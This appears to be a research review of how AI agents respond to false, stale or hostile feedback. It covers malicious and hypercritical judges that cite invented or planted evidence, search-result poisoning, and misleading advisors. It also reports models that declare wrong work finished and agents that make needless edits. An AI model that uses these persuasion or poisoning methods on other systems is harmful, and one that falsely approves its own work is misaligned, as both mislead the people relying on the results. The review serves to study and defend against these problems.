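Few controlled tests examine feedback that offers a poor suggestion for fixing a wrong answer. *Critique-RL* (2025), which trains models to write critiques, scores a critique's verdict separately from its overall quality. It describes a case in which the original answer was wrong and a poor suggestion led to another wrong answer. This case shows that the problem occurs, but not how often.

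*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how different flaws in critiques affect a model trained on them. Experts criticised model-written video captions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced altered versions of their critiques, each with one kind of flaw. The researchers then trained a model on each version and tested whether it could tell a corrected caption from the original, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was 89.8% with the experts' critiques, 67.2% when the critiques noted errors without explaining the fix, 56.6% when they left out a needed correction and 47.1% when they contained a false point. False points lowered accuracy the most, but an agent that receives one bad critique during a task may respond differently from a model trained on many.

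*Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) provides a closer test, from program repair. It used 177 failing programs in which test results pointed to particular lines. Three models of 26 to 32 billion parameters had 16 attempts under each of three conditions: rewriting the lines the tests pointed to, rewriting an equally long passage elsewhere in the program, or writing a new solution without seeing the old one.

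Rewriting the suspicious lines succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 1.1% for the random passage. In 11 cases, only rewriting the suspicious lines led to a solution, and in one case only rewriting the random passage did. The difference was not significant for any single model after correction for multiple comparisons, so Jha calls it suggestive. The models could edit only the passage they were given, whereas an agent that reads a wrong diagnosis can still look elsewhere.

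New solutions succeeded in 10.1% of attempts, more than either kind of edit. Resonance-8B also corrected about 17% of its wrong answers when it simply tried again, but only about 6% after a complaint. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) found a similar pattern in very small code models on 290 problems that eight earlier attempts had failed to solve. The models solved fewer problems when they saw only the failing code than when they started afresh. Adding facts from test runs raised the total to 26, the same as starting afresh. The models also solved a net 15 more problems with these facts than with a placebo of generic bullet points in the same layout, so they were probably using the facts' content. For models of this size, a correct verdict may be useful mainly as a signal to start again.

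An agent can also misdiagnose an error when the feedback is a correct verdict with no explanation. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in an agent's memory system and told the model only that its answers were wrong. In rounds two to four, the model blamed the step that produces the answer in about 60% of its diagnoses. Storage became the most common diagnosis only in the fifth round.

Finding the error and repairing it were separate problems. When the memory had lost a detail, the model located the error 68% of the time but recovered the right answer only 30% of the time. When a detail was distorted, the model located the error 57% of the time and recovered the right answer 67% of the time.

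*From Finding to Fixing* (2026) analysed 16,248 repair attempts on larger programs and also found that more accurate fault locations did not consistently lead to more repairs, while a description of the bug's cause could help further. A wrong location can still do harm. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) describes a case in which extra files in the prompt led the model to edit one of them instead of the faulty code. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), the most common error in model-written repairs was a wrong idea of where the bug came from, followed by a wrong repair strategy. The models made these errors while repairing code, not reviewing it, but the results suggest that a model reviewer would often get the diagnosis wrong too.

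### True reports about old code

Stale evidence is a true report about an earlier version of the work, presented as if it described the current one. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, isolated its effect by starting every comparison from the same programs. In an ordinary repair loop, the type of feedback influences which programs become correct, so a comparison of later failures would involve different sets of programs.

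One study took 27 Python tasks from HumanEval and used one wrong and one correct program for each as fixed starting points. The model revised each program once per random seed under several evidence conditions, with five seeds, giving 135 revisions per condition. Its instructions allowed it to return the code unchanged. A program counted as correct only if it passed the visible tests and two further sets of tests that the model never saw.

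For the correct programs, the stale evidence was a failure trace from the wrong version, a record of test inputs with expected and actual outputs. One control was neutral text with the same number of characters, which contained nothing about the task or the tests. The table gives the number of correct programs broken, out of 135, by two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5:

| Evidence | 7B model | 14B model |
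|---|---|---|
| Current pass-or-fail result | 0 | 4 |
| Current trace | 5 | 4 |
| No evidence | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 2 | 17 |
| Stale trace | 12 | 34 |

Given stale traces, the 14B model broke 34 of 135 programs (25.2%), compared with four (3.0%) given current traces. Gao and colleagues planned six comparisons for each model and applied a Holm correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter to account for multiple comparisons. Only the 22.2-point difference between stale and current traces was significant after correction (p = 0.034). The 12.6-point difference between stale traces and neutral text was not (p = 0.39), and none of the comparisons for the 7B model came close to significance. The apparent increase in harm from the 7B to the 14B model was also not significant after correction.

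The neutral-text control also did harm. The 14B model changed the code in 77.8% of cases with neutral text, nearly as often as with a stale trace (81.5%) and much more often than with a current trace (47.4%). Some of the damage therefore seems to come from having a long block of text in the prompt, whatever it contains. Of the programs that the model changed, roughly 31% broke with a stale trace and 16% with neutral text, so the stale content probably mattered too.

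One of the tasks was a cipher that shifts every letter four places, so that "hi" becomes "lm". The original program shifted letters 12 places, which turns "hi" into "tu". A test report that this version returned "tu" instead of "lm" would be true. The repaired program returns "lm" and passes the test. But when the 7B model received the old report with the repaired program, it changed the shift from 4 back to 12 with all five seeds. The expected outputs in the report were still right, and running the repaired program once would have shown that it already produced them.

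The 14B model did not repeat this mistake, though it broke other programs. Its 34 failures came from 12 of the 27 tasks, while the 7B model's failures with correct starting code came from four. Five of those failures, all with current traces, were counted because the model replied that it was done without including any code, not because it made a bad edit.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of old evidence from the effect of a wrong verdict. For a correct program, the current trace shows passing tests and the stale trace shows failures, so the traces differ in both age and verdict. Testing the same frozen programs with a false report of failure and no supporting evidence would help separate the two effects, but this part of the study didn't include that test.

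Agents also act on outdated bug reports in full software projects. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 real bug reports after applying the correct fix. Across five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, agents made unnecessary changes to executable code in 35% to 65% of cases. A needless change can leave the program working, so this isn't a corruption rate, but it shows that the tendency isn't limited to small models or short functions.

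### When the agent has to revise again

Even with current and accurate evidence, the model sometimes broke correct code when it had to revise again. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues had the 7B model revise 30 programs three times each, whether or not they were already correct. With current traces, 82.0% of runs had a correct program after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. By the end, 85.3% of runs had produced a correct program at some point, but 16.0% of all runs had produced one and then lost it.

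Current pass-or-fail results were less useful at first but safer later. Success was 70.0% after the first two revisions and 72.0% after the third, and 8.0% of runs lost a correct program. With stale traces, success rose from 68.7% to 71.3% and then fell to 66.0%. More rounds therefore did not consistently help or hurt. An agent may take an instruction to revise as a sign that something is wrong, even when it comes with a report that every test passes. An agent that can stop after a pass might not lose these correct programs.

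### Evidence that covers too little, and false approval

Test results can be accurate for the current program and still miss the bug. Jha started with 488 programs that failed a full set of tests. Of these, 212 (43%) passed every test a user would normally see and failed only hidden ones. A repair loop that runs only after a visible failure would leave these programs unchanged.

Some tools have the same gap by design. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) describes repair systems in which a solver returns an error trace only when a program fails to run properly. A program that runs but solves the wrong problem therefore produces no feedback. Adding a model as a critic provides feedback on such programs, but the critic can miss real errors and report errors in correct work.

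False approval is common when models judge their own work. Gao and colleagues replayed their forced revisions, stopping as soon as the 7B model declared the program finished. The model did so in 99.8% of the runs, and 29.5% of those programs were wrong. In *Self-Contrast*, reflection corrected 48 wrong answers and left 269 wrong, so c was about 15%. Many of the evaluations in that study called for no revision.

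A separate judge can miss errors too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where a revision made with feedback had fixed the planted error and one made without feedback had not. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the fixed version in 80.9% of cases when Qwen3-8B had written both revisions, but in only 54.6% when Gemini 3 Flash had. The remaining errors in the stronger model's answers were probably harder to notice.

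Approval does harm mainly by leaving wrong answers in place, which lowers the correction rate. It can't make a correct answer wrong unless the agent edits the answer anyway, so an experiment that starts only from correct answers will miss almost all the harm.

### Hard cases

Suppose a user asks for code that sums the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the agent uses the formula n(n+1)/2. The user then says this is wrong because the sum should leave out n. The complaint is wrong about the original request, but it adds a new requirement, which n(n−1)/2 meets. An evaluator who scores the revision against the original task would record that the agent corrupted a correct answer, even though it did what the user now wants.

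Users in real conversations may often give feedback that adds a new requirement rather than correcting an error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A model that screened feedback from real conversations judged only 47.9% of it relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. Much of the rest may concern personal preferences rather than errors. The agent should follow the new requirement without recording its first answer as wrong, especially if it stores lessons for later tasks.

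A bug report can also be partly out of date. Gloaguen and colleagues tested 150 issues in which a weaker model had already applied an incorrect patch. The original report no longer matched the code exactly, but the bug still needed fixing. Sonnet 4.6 made a meaningful change in only 29.3% of cases and resolved 8.7% of the issues, compared with 27.3% of the same issues without the incorrect patch. An agent that dismisses every old report would avoid needless edits but leave bugs like these in place.

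Feedback can give the wrong diagnosis but the right fix. A reviewer might say that n(n−1)/2 fails because large numbers exceed the computer's limit, then recommend n(n+1)/2. Following the advice repairs the function, so the message isn't misleading for this task, even though its explanation is false. *Critique-RL* reports that 96.2% of 600 sampled critiques that had led to a correction had the right verdict, while the rest helped despite a wrong one. An evaluator therefore needs to record the error in a message separately from the result of following it.

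A criticism can also be correct but incomplete. If a program has two bugs and the reviewer reports only one, fixing it helps, but the program still fails. The feedback is misleading if the reviewer implies that the rest of the program is correct. "Fix the loop" is a valid partial correction, while "fix the loop and it's ready to submit" also includes a false approval.

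## The reviewer's intent and the evidence behind a criticism

The same false criticism can come from an honest reviewer or a saboteur, and it can rest on nothing, on an invented study or on a real web page. In June 2025, Ming and colleagues separated the reviewer's intent from the evidence and tested both in a generator-judge workflow. Their first axis is the judge's intent:

- A constructive judge tries to help the generator.
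- A hypercritical judge says that every answer is wrong.
- A malicious judge attacks only correct answers.

The second axis is the knowledge behind the criticism:

- A no-knowledge judge complains without giving a reason.
- A parametric-knowledge judge argues from what the model learned in training and may invent its support.
- A grounded-knowledge judge searches the web and quotes what it finds.

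Earlier studies had mostly used constructive judges, so Ming and colleagues concentrated on hypercritical and malicious ones, at all three levels of knowledge.

### Building the judges

The no-knowledge judge returned a remark picked at random from a short list of discouraging ones. The parametric-knowledge judge was a language model that read the question and the answer and wrote its criticism in one of two styles. In the strategic style, the criticism was scholarly in tone and cited invented studies, statistics and experts. In the persuasive style, it was conversational and meant to undermine the generator's confidence, for instance by questioning whether it was sure. If the generator named Shakespeare as the author of *Hamlet*, a malicious judge might reply that recent scholarship favours Christopher Marlowe.

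In the main experiments, the same model served as both generator and reviewer, so GPT-4o had to resist arguments written by GPT-4o. Because the generator was instructed to assess the feedback critically and revise only with good reason, the results come from agents that had already been warned.

All five generators date from April 2025 or earlier. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o are ordinary chat models, while o3-mini and o4-mini reason at length before they answer. The no-knowledge and parametric-knowledge judges criticised answers to four sets of questions:

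- ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice school science
- WinoGrande, where the model decides which of two nouns fits a sentence
- GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science with four options
- SimpleQA, short factual questions without options

### Complaints without reasons and invented evidence

On ARC-Challenge, one complaint without a reason lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 96.5% to 76.0%, while invented evidence from a strategic judge lowered it to 54.6%. The bare complaint was therefore enough to cause about half of the larger loss. Qwen2.5 lost only about 6 points after a bare complaint but 27 after invented evidence, so most of its larger loss came from the evidence. o4-mini lost about 5 points after a bare complaint and 2 to 3 after invented evidence.

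The table gives accuracy before and after one round with a hypercritical judge:

| Model | ARC before | ARC, strategic | ARC, persuasive | WinoGrande before | WinoGrande, strategic | WinoGrande, persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% | 74.8% | 60.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.3% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 72.4% | 48.0% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 96.5% | 54.6% | 63.6% | 87.1% | 39.8% | 50.0% |
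| o3-mini | 97.2% | 92.9% | 87.2% | 88.5% | 83.1% | 72.7% |
| o4-mini | 97.6% | 95.4% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 88.3% | 77.5% |

With the strategic judge, GPT-4o scored 39.8% on WinoGrande, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Confusion alone would not explain a score that low. GPT-4o must have switched away from the right noun on most of the questions it had first answered correctly.

The strategic style, which cites invented studies, lowered GPT-4o's score by 9 to 10 points more than the persuasive style, which uses rhetorical questions. For o3-mini and o4-mini, the persuasive style lowered scores by 4 to 11 points more than the strategic one. This is speculative, but a model that reasons at length may be able to test and reject a specific claim, whereas a vague doubt contains nothing to refute.

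*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) provides further evidence that a verdict can do harm even without a supporting argument. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 abandoned some correct answers when the criticism included a statement that they had judged the case incorrectly, but criticism of their reasoning without that statement caused no reversals. The samples were small, with 20 correct answers per model in the main comparison, so the experiment could easily have missed a low rate of reversals.

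A more capable judge made invented evidence more damaging. In the strategic style, Qwen2.5's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell to 68.0% when it judged itself and to 60.4% when GPT-4.1 was the judge. On WinoGrande, its accuracy with a malicious strategic judge was 34.8% when Qwen2.5 was the judge and 18.8% when GPT-4.1 was. In the persuasive style, changing the judge changed accuracy by less than two points on either dataset. GPT-4.1 was apparently better at making up evidence but no better at raising doubt. Ming and colleagues tested only this pairing of a weaker generator with a stronger judge.

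### What a malicious judge adds

Accuracy was lower with the malicious judge than with the hypercritical one in every test of invented evidence. On GPQA, for example, GPT-4o's accuracy was 33.9% with the strategic hypercritical judge and 18.4% with the strategic malicious judge. The malicious judge does not criticize wrong answers, so the generator gets no prompt to correct them, while the hypercritical judge objects to every answer, and some of its objections lead to corrections. This is a simpler explanation for the gap than hostile criticism being more persuasive.

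GPT-4o's results on GPQA allow a check. It first answered 44.1% of the questions correctly, and 18.4 points of that survived the malicious judge. The other 55.9% of its answers were wrong, and GPT-4o corrected 31.1% of those after hypercritical feedback, which is worth 17.4 points. If correct answers fare equally well with both judges, accuracy under the hypercritical judge should be 18.4 + 17.4 = 35.8%, close to the reported 33.9%. The same sum works for all five models:

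| Model | Correct at first | Left by malicious judge | Gained from corrections | Expected with hypercritical judge | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.6% | 14.8% | 15.6 points | 30.4% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 38.3% | 13.1% | 15.4 points | 28.5% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 18.4% | 17.4 points | 35.8% | 33.9% |
| o3-mini | 70.0% | 51.2% | 12.6 points | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 58.1% | 9.9 points | 68.0% | 67.7% |

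Every estimate is within two points of the reported figure, so the two judges did about equal damage to correct answers and differed mainly in when they gave feedback. This isn't surprising, because the instructions for the hypercritical judge also told it to be "deceptive" and suggested citing misleading studies and fictional experts. The experiment therefore doesn't compare a deliberately misleading reviewer with an honest but mistaken one.

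A malicious judge also needs to know which answers are correct, and a real saboteur often won't know. Without that knowledge, it has to attack every answer, like the hypercritical judge, and will sometimes help the agent by accident. This limits an attacker who wants the agent to give a wrong answer and doesn't care which one. It matters less to an attacker who wants a particular outcome, such as the sale of a certain product, and can push for it every time.

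The malicious condition is a convenient way to measure the corruption rate. If the generator doesn't change its wrong answers when the judge gives no feedback, the corruption rate is one minus the ratio of final to initial accuracy. On GPQA, this gives 58% for GPT-4o and 15% for o4-mini. The malicious condition can't measure the correction rate, and neither can *Who Flips?* (2026), which challenges only initially correct answers, using counterarguments from the same model or from others.

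Combining these figures with the correction rates after hypercritical feedback gives a balanced accuracy of 0.36 for GPT-4o and 0.58 for o4-mini, compared with 0.5 for an agent that ignores all feedback. Even when GPT-4o corrected its answers, the criticism may have helped little, because its correction rate of 31.1% is slightly below the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three remaining options.

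Correction rates varied mostly with the kind of question. With a persuasive judge, GPT-4o corrected 77.6% of its wrong answers on WinoGrande, where there are only two options and rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. It corrected 13.1% on SimpleQA, where it has to produce an answer without options. All five models corrected fewer SimpleQA answers when the strategic judge invented evidence than when the judge gave no reason for its criticism. GPT-4o's rates were 3.6% and 15.2% respectively. The invented evidence may have led models to another wrong answer.

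### Four rounds of criticism

Ming and colleagues also ran four rounds with a hypercritical judge. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 fell and rose in alternate rounds. One of the most common patterns for a single question was right, wrong, right, wrong, right. o4-mini was much steadier, and none of its five most common patterns alternated this way.

Ming and colleagues take the alternation as a sign that the models were uncertain about those questions, even though their first answers were right. But a model that changes its answer whenever someone criticises it would produce the same pattern, because the hypercritical judge rejects the replacement too. Aneesh and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their chemistry model's behaviour, concluding that it treats negative feedback as an instruction to change the answer rather than as evidence.

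The formula for repeated rounds also predicts a zigzag for such a model. When the correction rate c and the corruption rate γ add up to more than 1, the factor 1 − c − γ is negative and accuracy overshoots its long-run level each round. For GPT-4o on WinoGrande with a strategic judge, γ is about 0.63 and c about 0.66. If these rates stayed constant, its accuracy would go from 87% to about 40%, then 54%, then 50%. o4-mini's rates add up to only about 0.52, so its accuracy would fall steadily towards its long-run level.

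Later rounds brought few corrections. On ARC-Challenge, GPT-4o initially got about 15 answers wrong. It had corrected none of them after two rounds, three after three rounds, and none after four. On GPQA, where it initially made more errors, it had corrected 23.1% of them after two rounds, 29.9% after three, and 20.5% after four.

Helpful critics can also cause reversals, so a drop in accuracy between rounds is weak evidence of a hostile judge. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 combinations of models and benchmarks with constructive critics over four rounds. Accuracy dropped at some point in nine of them, partly because the critics faulted steps that were already correct or made vague comments on nearly finished solutions. Accuracy still usually rose overall. One GPT-5.4 set-up scored 87.9% on GPQA after the first round,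 then 94.4%, 93.9% and 94.9% after the next three.

### Evidence from real web pages

A judge that quotes real sources is harder to test, because many questions have no credible evidence for a wrong answer. For example, no serious web page names a capital of France other than Paris. Ming and colleagues therefore built WAFER-QA (Web-Augmented Feedback for Evaluating Reasoning), a fixed set of questions for which credible evidence for a wrong answer does exist.

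For each candidate question, a web-search agent running on GPT-4.1 looked for pages that supported an answer other than the reference answer. The agent searched three times, and the researchers kept a question only if all three searches found plausible evidence for the alternative. They also checked the contextual questions by hand. About a third of the candidates survived, in two groups:

- The 574 contextual questions come with a passage that determines the answer. They are from seven reading and trivia datasets, including NewsQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions.
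- The 708 non-contextual questions have no passage. They are from ARC-Challenge, GPQA and 20 subjects of MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. The subjects include nutrition, global facts and moral disputes. The researchers left out subjects such as abstract algebra, where most questions have one clear answer.

The judge then criticised the generator's answer, quoting the stored evidence. After one round, accuracy fell by more than 50% for most of the stronger models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, but not for o4-mini, the latest model. Results were similar with and without a passage. The real quotations misled o3-mini even though it had lost only about four points on ARC-Challenge when a hypercritical judge cited invented studies.

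These drops don't prove that real sources persuade models more than invented ones, because the judges worked on different questions. WAFER-QA contains only questions for which web sources support another answer, and a model may be less sure of its answers to those. A fairer comparison would give all three kinds of judge the same WAFER-QA questions.

The low correction rates on WAFER-QA, between 7.5% and 20.6%, are also hard to interpret because all the stored evidence supports an answer that differs from the reference answer. A generator that starts with a wrong answer and follows the evidence will still be wrong.

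### When changing the answer is reasonable

Some of the switches on WAFER-QA may be sensible. Suppose a question asks how long an aluminium can takes to break down, and the answer key gives 200 years. The agent answers 200 years, and the judge quotes an official page that gives 80 to 100. An agent that can't look anything up has only its memory to weigh against a published source. Changing the answer is defensible, but an evaluator who relies on the key would count it as a failure. The best response is probably to report that estimates differ.

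This objection is serious for the questions without a passage, because Ming and colleagues chose questions where plausible evidence contradicted the answer key. They accept that such questions may have more than one plausible answer, but their results support two replies to the objection.

In the contextual questions, if the agent has to answer from a passage that gives 200 years, a web page with another figure is irrelevant. Models still abandoned the answer in the passage about as readily as they abandoned answers from memory. This is good evidence of a real weakness, provided the task is to report what the passage contains. But Natural Questions and TriviaQA consist of factual questions, and a person who asked one might well want to know that the passage is out of date.

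The other reply comes from a separate test in which the instructions explicitly allowed several answers. Ming and colleagues measured the acknowledgment rate, the share of cases in which a model gave more than one answer or pointed out the ambiguity:

| Model | Hypercritical judge | Malicious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 13.7% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 26.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o | 26.1% | 15.4% |
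| o3-mini | 17.8% | 13.0% |
| o4-mini | 18.9% | 13.1% |

If models switched because they had weighed two credible answers, they would probably mention both more often. The rates are not conclusive, because a model could also decide that the new source was better. The lower rates with the malicious judge may be partly because it does not comment on wrong answers, which leaves the generator with less contrary evidence to acknowledge.

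The contextual results are therefore the stronger evidence that real quotations mislead agents. The non-contextual results reflect both gullibility and a reasonable willingness to learn from sources, and the accuracy figures do not separate the two.

### Results with newer models

No study seems to have repeated the whole design with models from 2026, but several have tested parts of it. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) compared plain disagreement with messages that cited a textbook by title and author only, so the agent couldn't check the citation. The book was real when the challenger was right and invented when the challenger was wrong.

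Citations made five of the seven models more likely to give in, including both GPT-6 models. They also made DeepSeek-V3.2 and three sizes of Ministral worse at telling right challengers from wrong ones. The GPT-6 models still did best, giving in to a wrong challenger in at most 25% of conversations, compared with 53% to 100% for the others. Real books always supported right answers, so a model that recognised a title could have used it as a clue that the answer was right.

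Made-up evidence can also affect whether an agent acts. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), 12 models had to decide whether to commit themselves on 24 events whose outcome they couldn't know. They committed in 24.5% of cases without a panel of evidence, 37.6% with a real panel and 36.8% with an entirely false one. The three Claude models committed in 1.4% of cases without a panel and 40.3% with either kind.

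Models sometimes follow invented evidence even when they can recognise it as invented. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports over a million trials in which six models weighed several conflicting sources, one of which might cite an impossibly narrow confidence interval. The models reliably detected such fabricated statistics in isolation but treated them as valid when combining sources. They sometimes endorsed a source even after noting its fabrication in their reasoning.

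Extra reasoning doesn't have a uniform effect either, though it seemed to protect o3-mini and o4-mini. Dunlap and colleagues tested GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort. On one question, it showed no sycophancy at the lowest level, but only because it was stubborn and resisted good feedback as well as bad, with a stubbornness index of 0.76 out of 1. At higher levels, its sycophancy index was between 0.06 and 0.10.

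*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of intent. Its agents had to find a safe download among real malicious websites, pick the best offer among listings that included a scam, or choose which of four proposed code changes fixed a security flaw. Before every decision, they received a suggestion from an advisor, played by GPT-5, that always had information identifying the best choice. The benevolent advisor recommended that choice, while the malicious one steered the agent away from it or towards the worst choice.

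Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, succeeded in about 70% of tasks without advice. Malicious advice lowered success by 40.6 points on average, and benevolent advice raised it by 19.9. Claude Opus 4.8's success fell by 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks when the advice was malicious. Models that did better without advice were not significantly better at resisting bad advice. The results for individual models are rough because there were only 24 tasks. Unlike Ming and colleagues' malicious judge, which attacks correct answers after they are given, this advisor gives advice before each choice.

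### Should an agent judge the content or the motive?

*Beyond Skepticism* (2026) describes a distinction from research on human communication between vigilance about what a source knows and vigilance about what it wants. An agent could try to assess both, or it could ignore the reviewer and look only at the criticism. The case for looking only at the criticism runs as follows:

1. A draft is right or wrong whatever the reviewer wants. The formula n(n+1)/2 adds up the numbers from 1 to n even if a friend objects to it.
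2. Honest and hostile reviewers can send identical messages, so the text is a poor guide to motive.
3. The agent can often check the content, for instance by running the function for n = 4.
4. A wrong guess about motive does harm in both directions. The agent may reject a valid criticism from a reviewer it distrusts or accept a mistake from one it trusts.
5. The agent should therefore check the content and leave motive aside.

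The first premise is true, but the agent doesn't know whether its draft is right, and the reviewer's habits are evidence about that. By Bayes' rule, a complaint changes the odds that the draft is wrong in this way:

odds after complaint = odds before × P(complaint | wrong) / P(complaint | correct)

The strength of a complaint as evidence depends on the ratio between how often the judge complains about wrong drafts and how often it complains about correct ones. A good constructive judge complains more often about wrong drafts, so its ratio is above 1. A hypercritical judge complains about every draft, so its ratio is exactly 1 and its verdict carries no information about whether a draft is correct. A malicious judge that complains about every correct draft and no wrong ones has a ratio of 0. An agent that knew this could infer that its draft was right whenever the judge complained and wrong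 whenever it didn't.

A defender of the argument can reply that the formula depends only on the record of when the reviewer complains, so an incompetent reviewer and a hostile one with the same record deserve the same weight. Agents can learn from such records in at least some settings. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites Epistemic Context Learning, a method by which models adjust their trust in a peer based on their past interactions.

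However, a model can know a source's track record without using it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) swapped the track records of two sources in a benchmark of 500 scenarios. Some of the 13 models they tested were almost equally good at recognising which source was more reliable, yet the effect of the swap on a model's choice ranged from almost nothing to a complete reversal.

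A reviewer's track record also doesn't protect against a patient adversary, who can give good advice on small matters for months and then mislead the agent when a lot depends on the answer. In this situation it helps to know what the reviewer stands to gain, which doesn't require inferring its motives from its tone.

The third premise fails when the agent can't evaluate the content. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) considers the same problem for people reading AI-written text. It argues that they should judge the content because a language model offers no real source to assess. But it also cites research showing that readers turn to the source when they can't evaluate the content. An agent without a search tool is in that position when a judge cites a textbook or disputes a SimpleQA answer.

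A search tool helps only if its results are trustworthy. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* planted authoritative-sounding false pages for search agents to find. In controlled tests, about 80% of queries returned the attacker's answer, and nearly one in four still did when the false pages were mixed with more than 100,000 clean documents. A judge's quotation can therefore be genuine and checkable even if it comes from a planted page.

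A reviewer's motive can also affect how much weight true evidence deserves. WAFER-QA's search agent had instructions to find support for a different answer, and it quoted what supported that answer. A page found this way is weaker evidence than the same page at the top of a neutral search, because the searcher passed over everything on the other side. The agent receiving the criticism can't see this selection in the quotation, but it can compensate by searching for evidence in favour of its own answer, which is again a check on content. If it can't search, it should give less weight to evidence from a reviewer who was looking for faults.

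The agent should therefore check the content of a criticism where it can and rely on the reviewer's record and incentives where it can't. It should still not guess at motive from the wording of a message, because Ming and colleagues' hypercritical and malicious judges did the same damage to correct answers.

Current models don't reliably act on their own assessment of the content. Robinson and colleagues had agents rate the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal) before its consequences were visible. The average was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for benevolent advice, so the agents could tell the two apart. Without this rating step, however, they often followed the bad advice. Telling models to use their judgement helps only partly. When Basta and colleagues instructed Llama 3.3 70B to revise only on evidence that survived a re-check, it accepted wrong claims of authority in 11%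 of conversations instead of 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of right ones, down from 99%.

Robinson and colleagues compared a warning about motive with a procedure that separates the content from the message. The warning told agents that the advice could be helpful or manipulative and that they should follow it only if they believed it was correct. In the procedure, which they call a vigilance harness, one model call extracts the advised action, a second rates it without seeing the advisor's words, and a third picks an action without any advice. The table gives average success compared with agents that had no advisor:

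| Set-up | Malicious advice | Benevolent advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | −40.6 points | +19.9 points |
| Warning | −22.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Vigilance harness | −4.2 points | +2.7 points |

The harness removed most of the harm and most of the benefit of advice, so its agents did about as well as agents with no advisor. When the advice differs from the agent's own choice, the harness follows the advice only if its trust in the advisor exceeds the agent's usual success rate, which was about 0.7. Trust starts at 0.5. After one decision, a perfect rating raises it to 0.75, but the average rating for good advice raises it only to 0.57. The shopping and code tasks consist of a single decision, so trust in a good advisor had almost no chance to rise high enough.

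## Users, other models and the agent itself as sources of feedback

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each labeled as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. These labels give an agent some idea of where a claim comes from, even when it can't check the claim. Researchers can measure how much the source matters by keeping the wording of a wrong claim the same and changing only the label.

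### One error under two labels

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) ran this test on 14 open-weight models that answer without reasoning at length. In one condition, Tsui wrote an error into the model's own reply and let the model continue. In the other, Tsui put the same error in the user's message and the model wrote a new reply. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 equals and the error was "The answer is 3." The model corrected this error in the user's message but ended its turn without comment when the error was in its own reply.

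The benchmark contains 286 trivial tasks like this one, 1,313 GSM8K solutions with a planted reasoning error, and 448 mathematical solutions with genuine mistakes by language models. Tsui defines the gap between the two conditions as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

The average blind spot was 64.5%. This is the relative drop in recovery rate from the user's errors to the model's own, not the share of errors that models miss. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28.4% of its own has a blind spot of 64.5%, and so does one that recovers from 20% of the user's errors and 7.1% of its own.

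Since the models could fix many of these errors in a user's message, they had the knowledge to fix them in their own replies. But the conditions differ in more than the label, as Tsui acknowledges. The model sees the user's error before it starts a reply and its own error partway through one, so some of the gap may come from a tendency to continue a reply the way it began.

Models that reason at length had a small or negative blind spot. Qwen3-14B's average accuracy after planted errors was 84.3% with reasoning and 11.7% without. Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised its accuracy without reasoning to 86.8%. Across all the models, adding this word reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

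Tsui traces the gap to training data. In five common sets of training conversations, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Tsui also found a direction in the activations of two small models that separates the user's errors from the model's own. Shifting the activations towards the user's side made the models correct more of their own errors, which is good evidence that labelling an error as the user's or the model's affects whether the model corrects it.

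### What later tests add

Planted errors exaggerate the practical problem. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, then presented them as coming from outside. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on how many they had the knowledge to catch, but it suggests that relabeling errors as external would, by itself, expose few natural ones. A model has already made its own mistake and failed to correct it, whereas a planted mistake may be one it would never make.

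Chen and colleagues moved a wrong claim between a model's thoughts, a user's message, a tool result and system memory, and found no fixed ranking of sources. The memory label usually led to the most corrections in mathematics. A user's message usually did in logic puzzles, where it raised Llama-3.3-70B's flagging rate by 93.3 percentage points, compared with 26.7 for a tool result. For Qwen2.5-72B, part of the increase came from setting the claim apart with brackets or tags, and the rest came from the role label.

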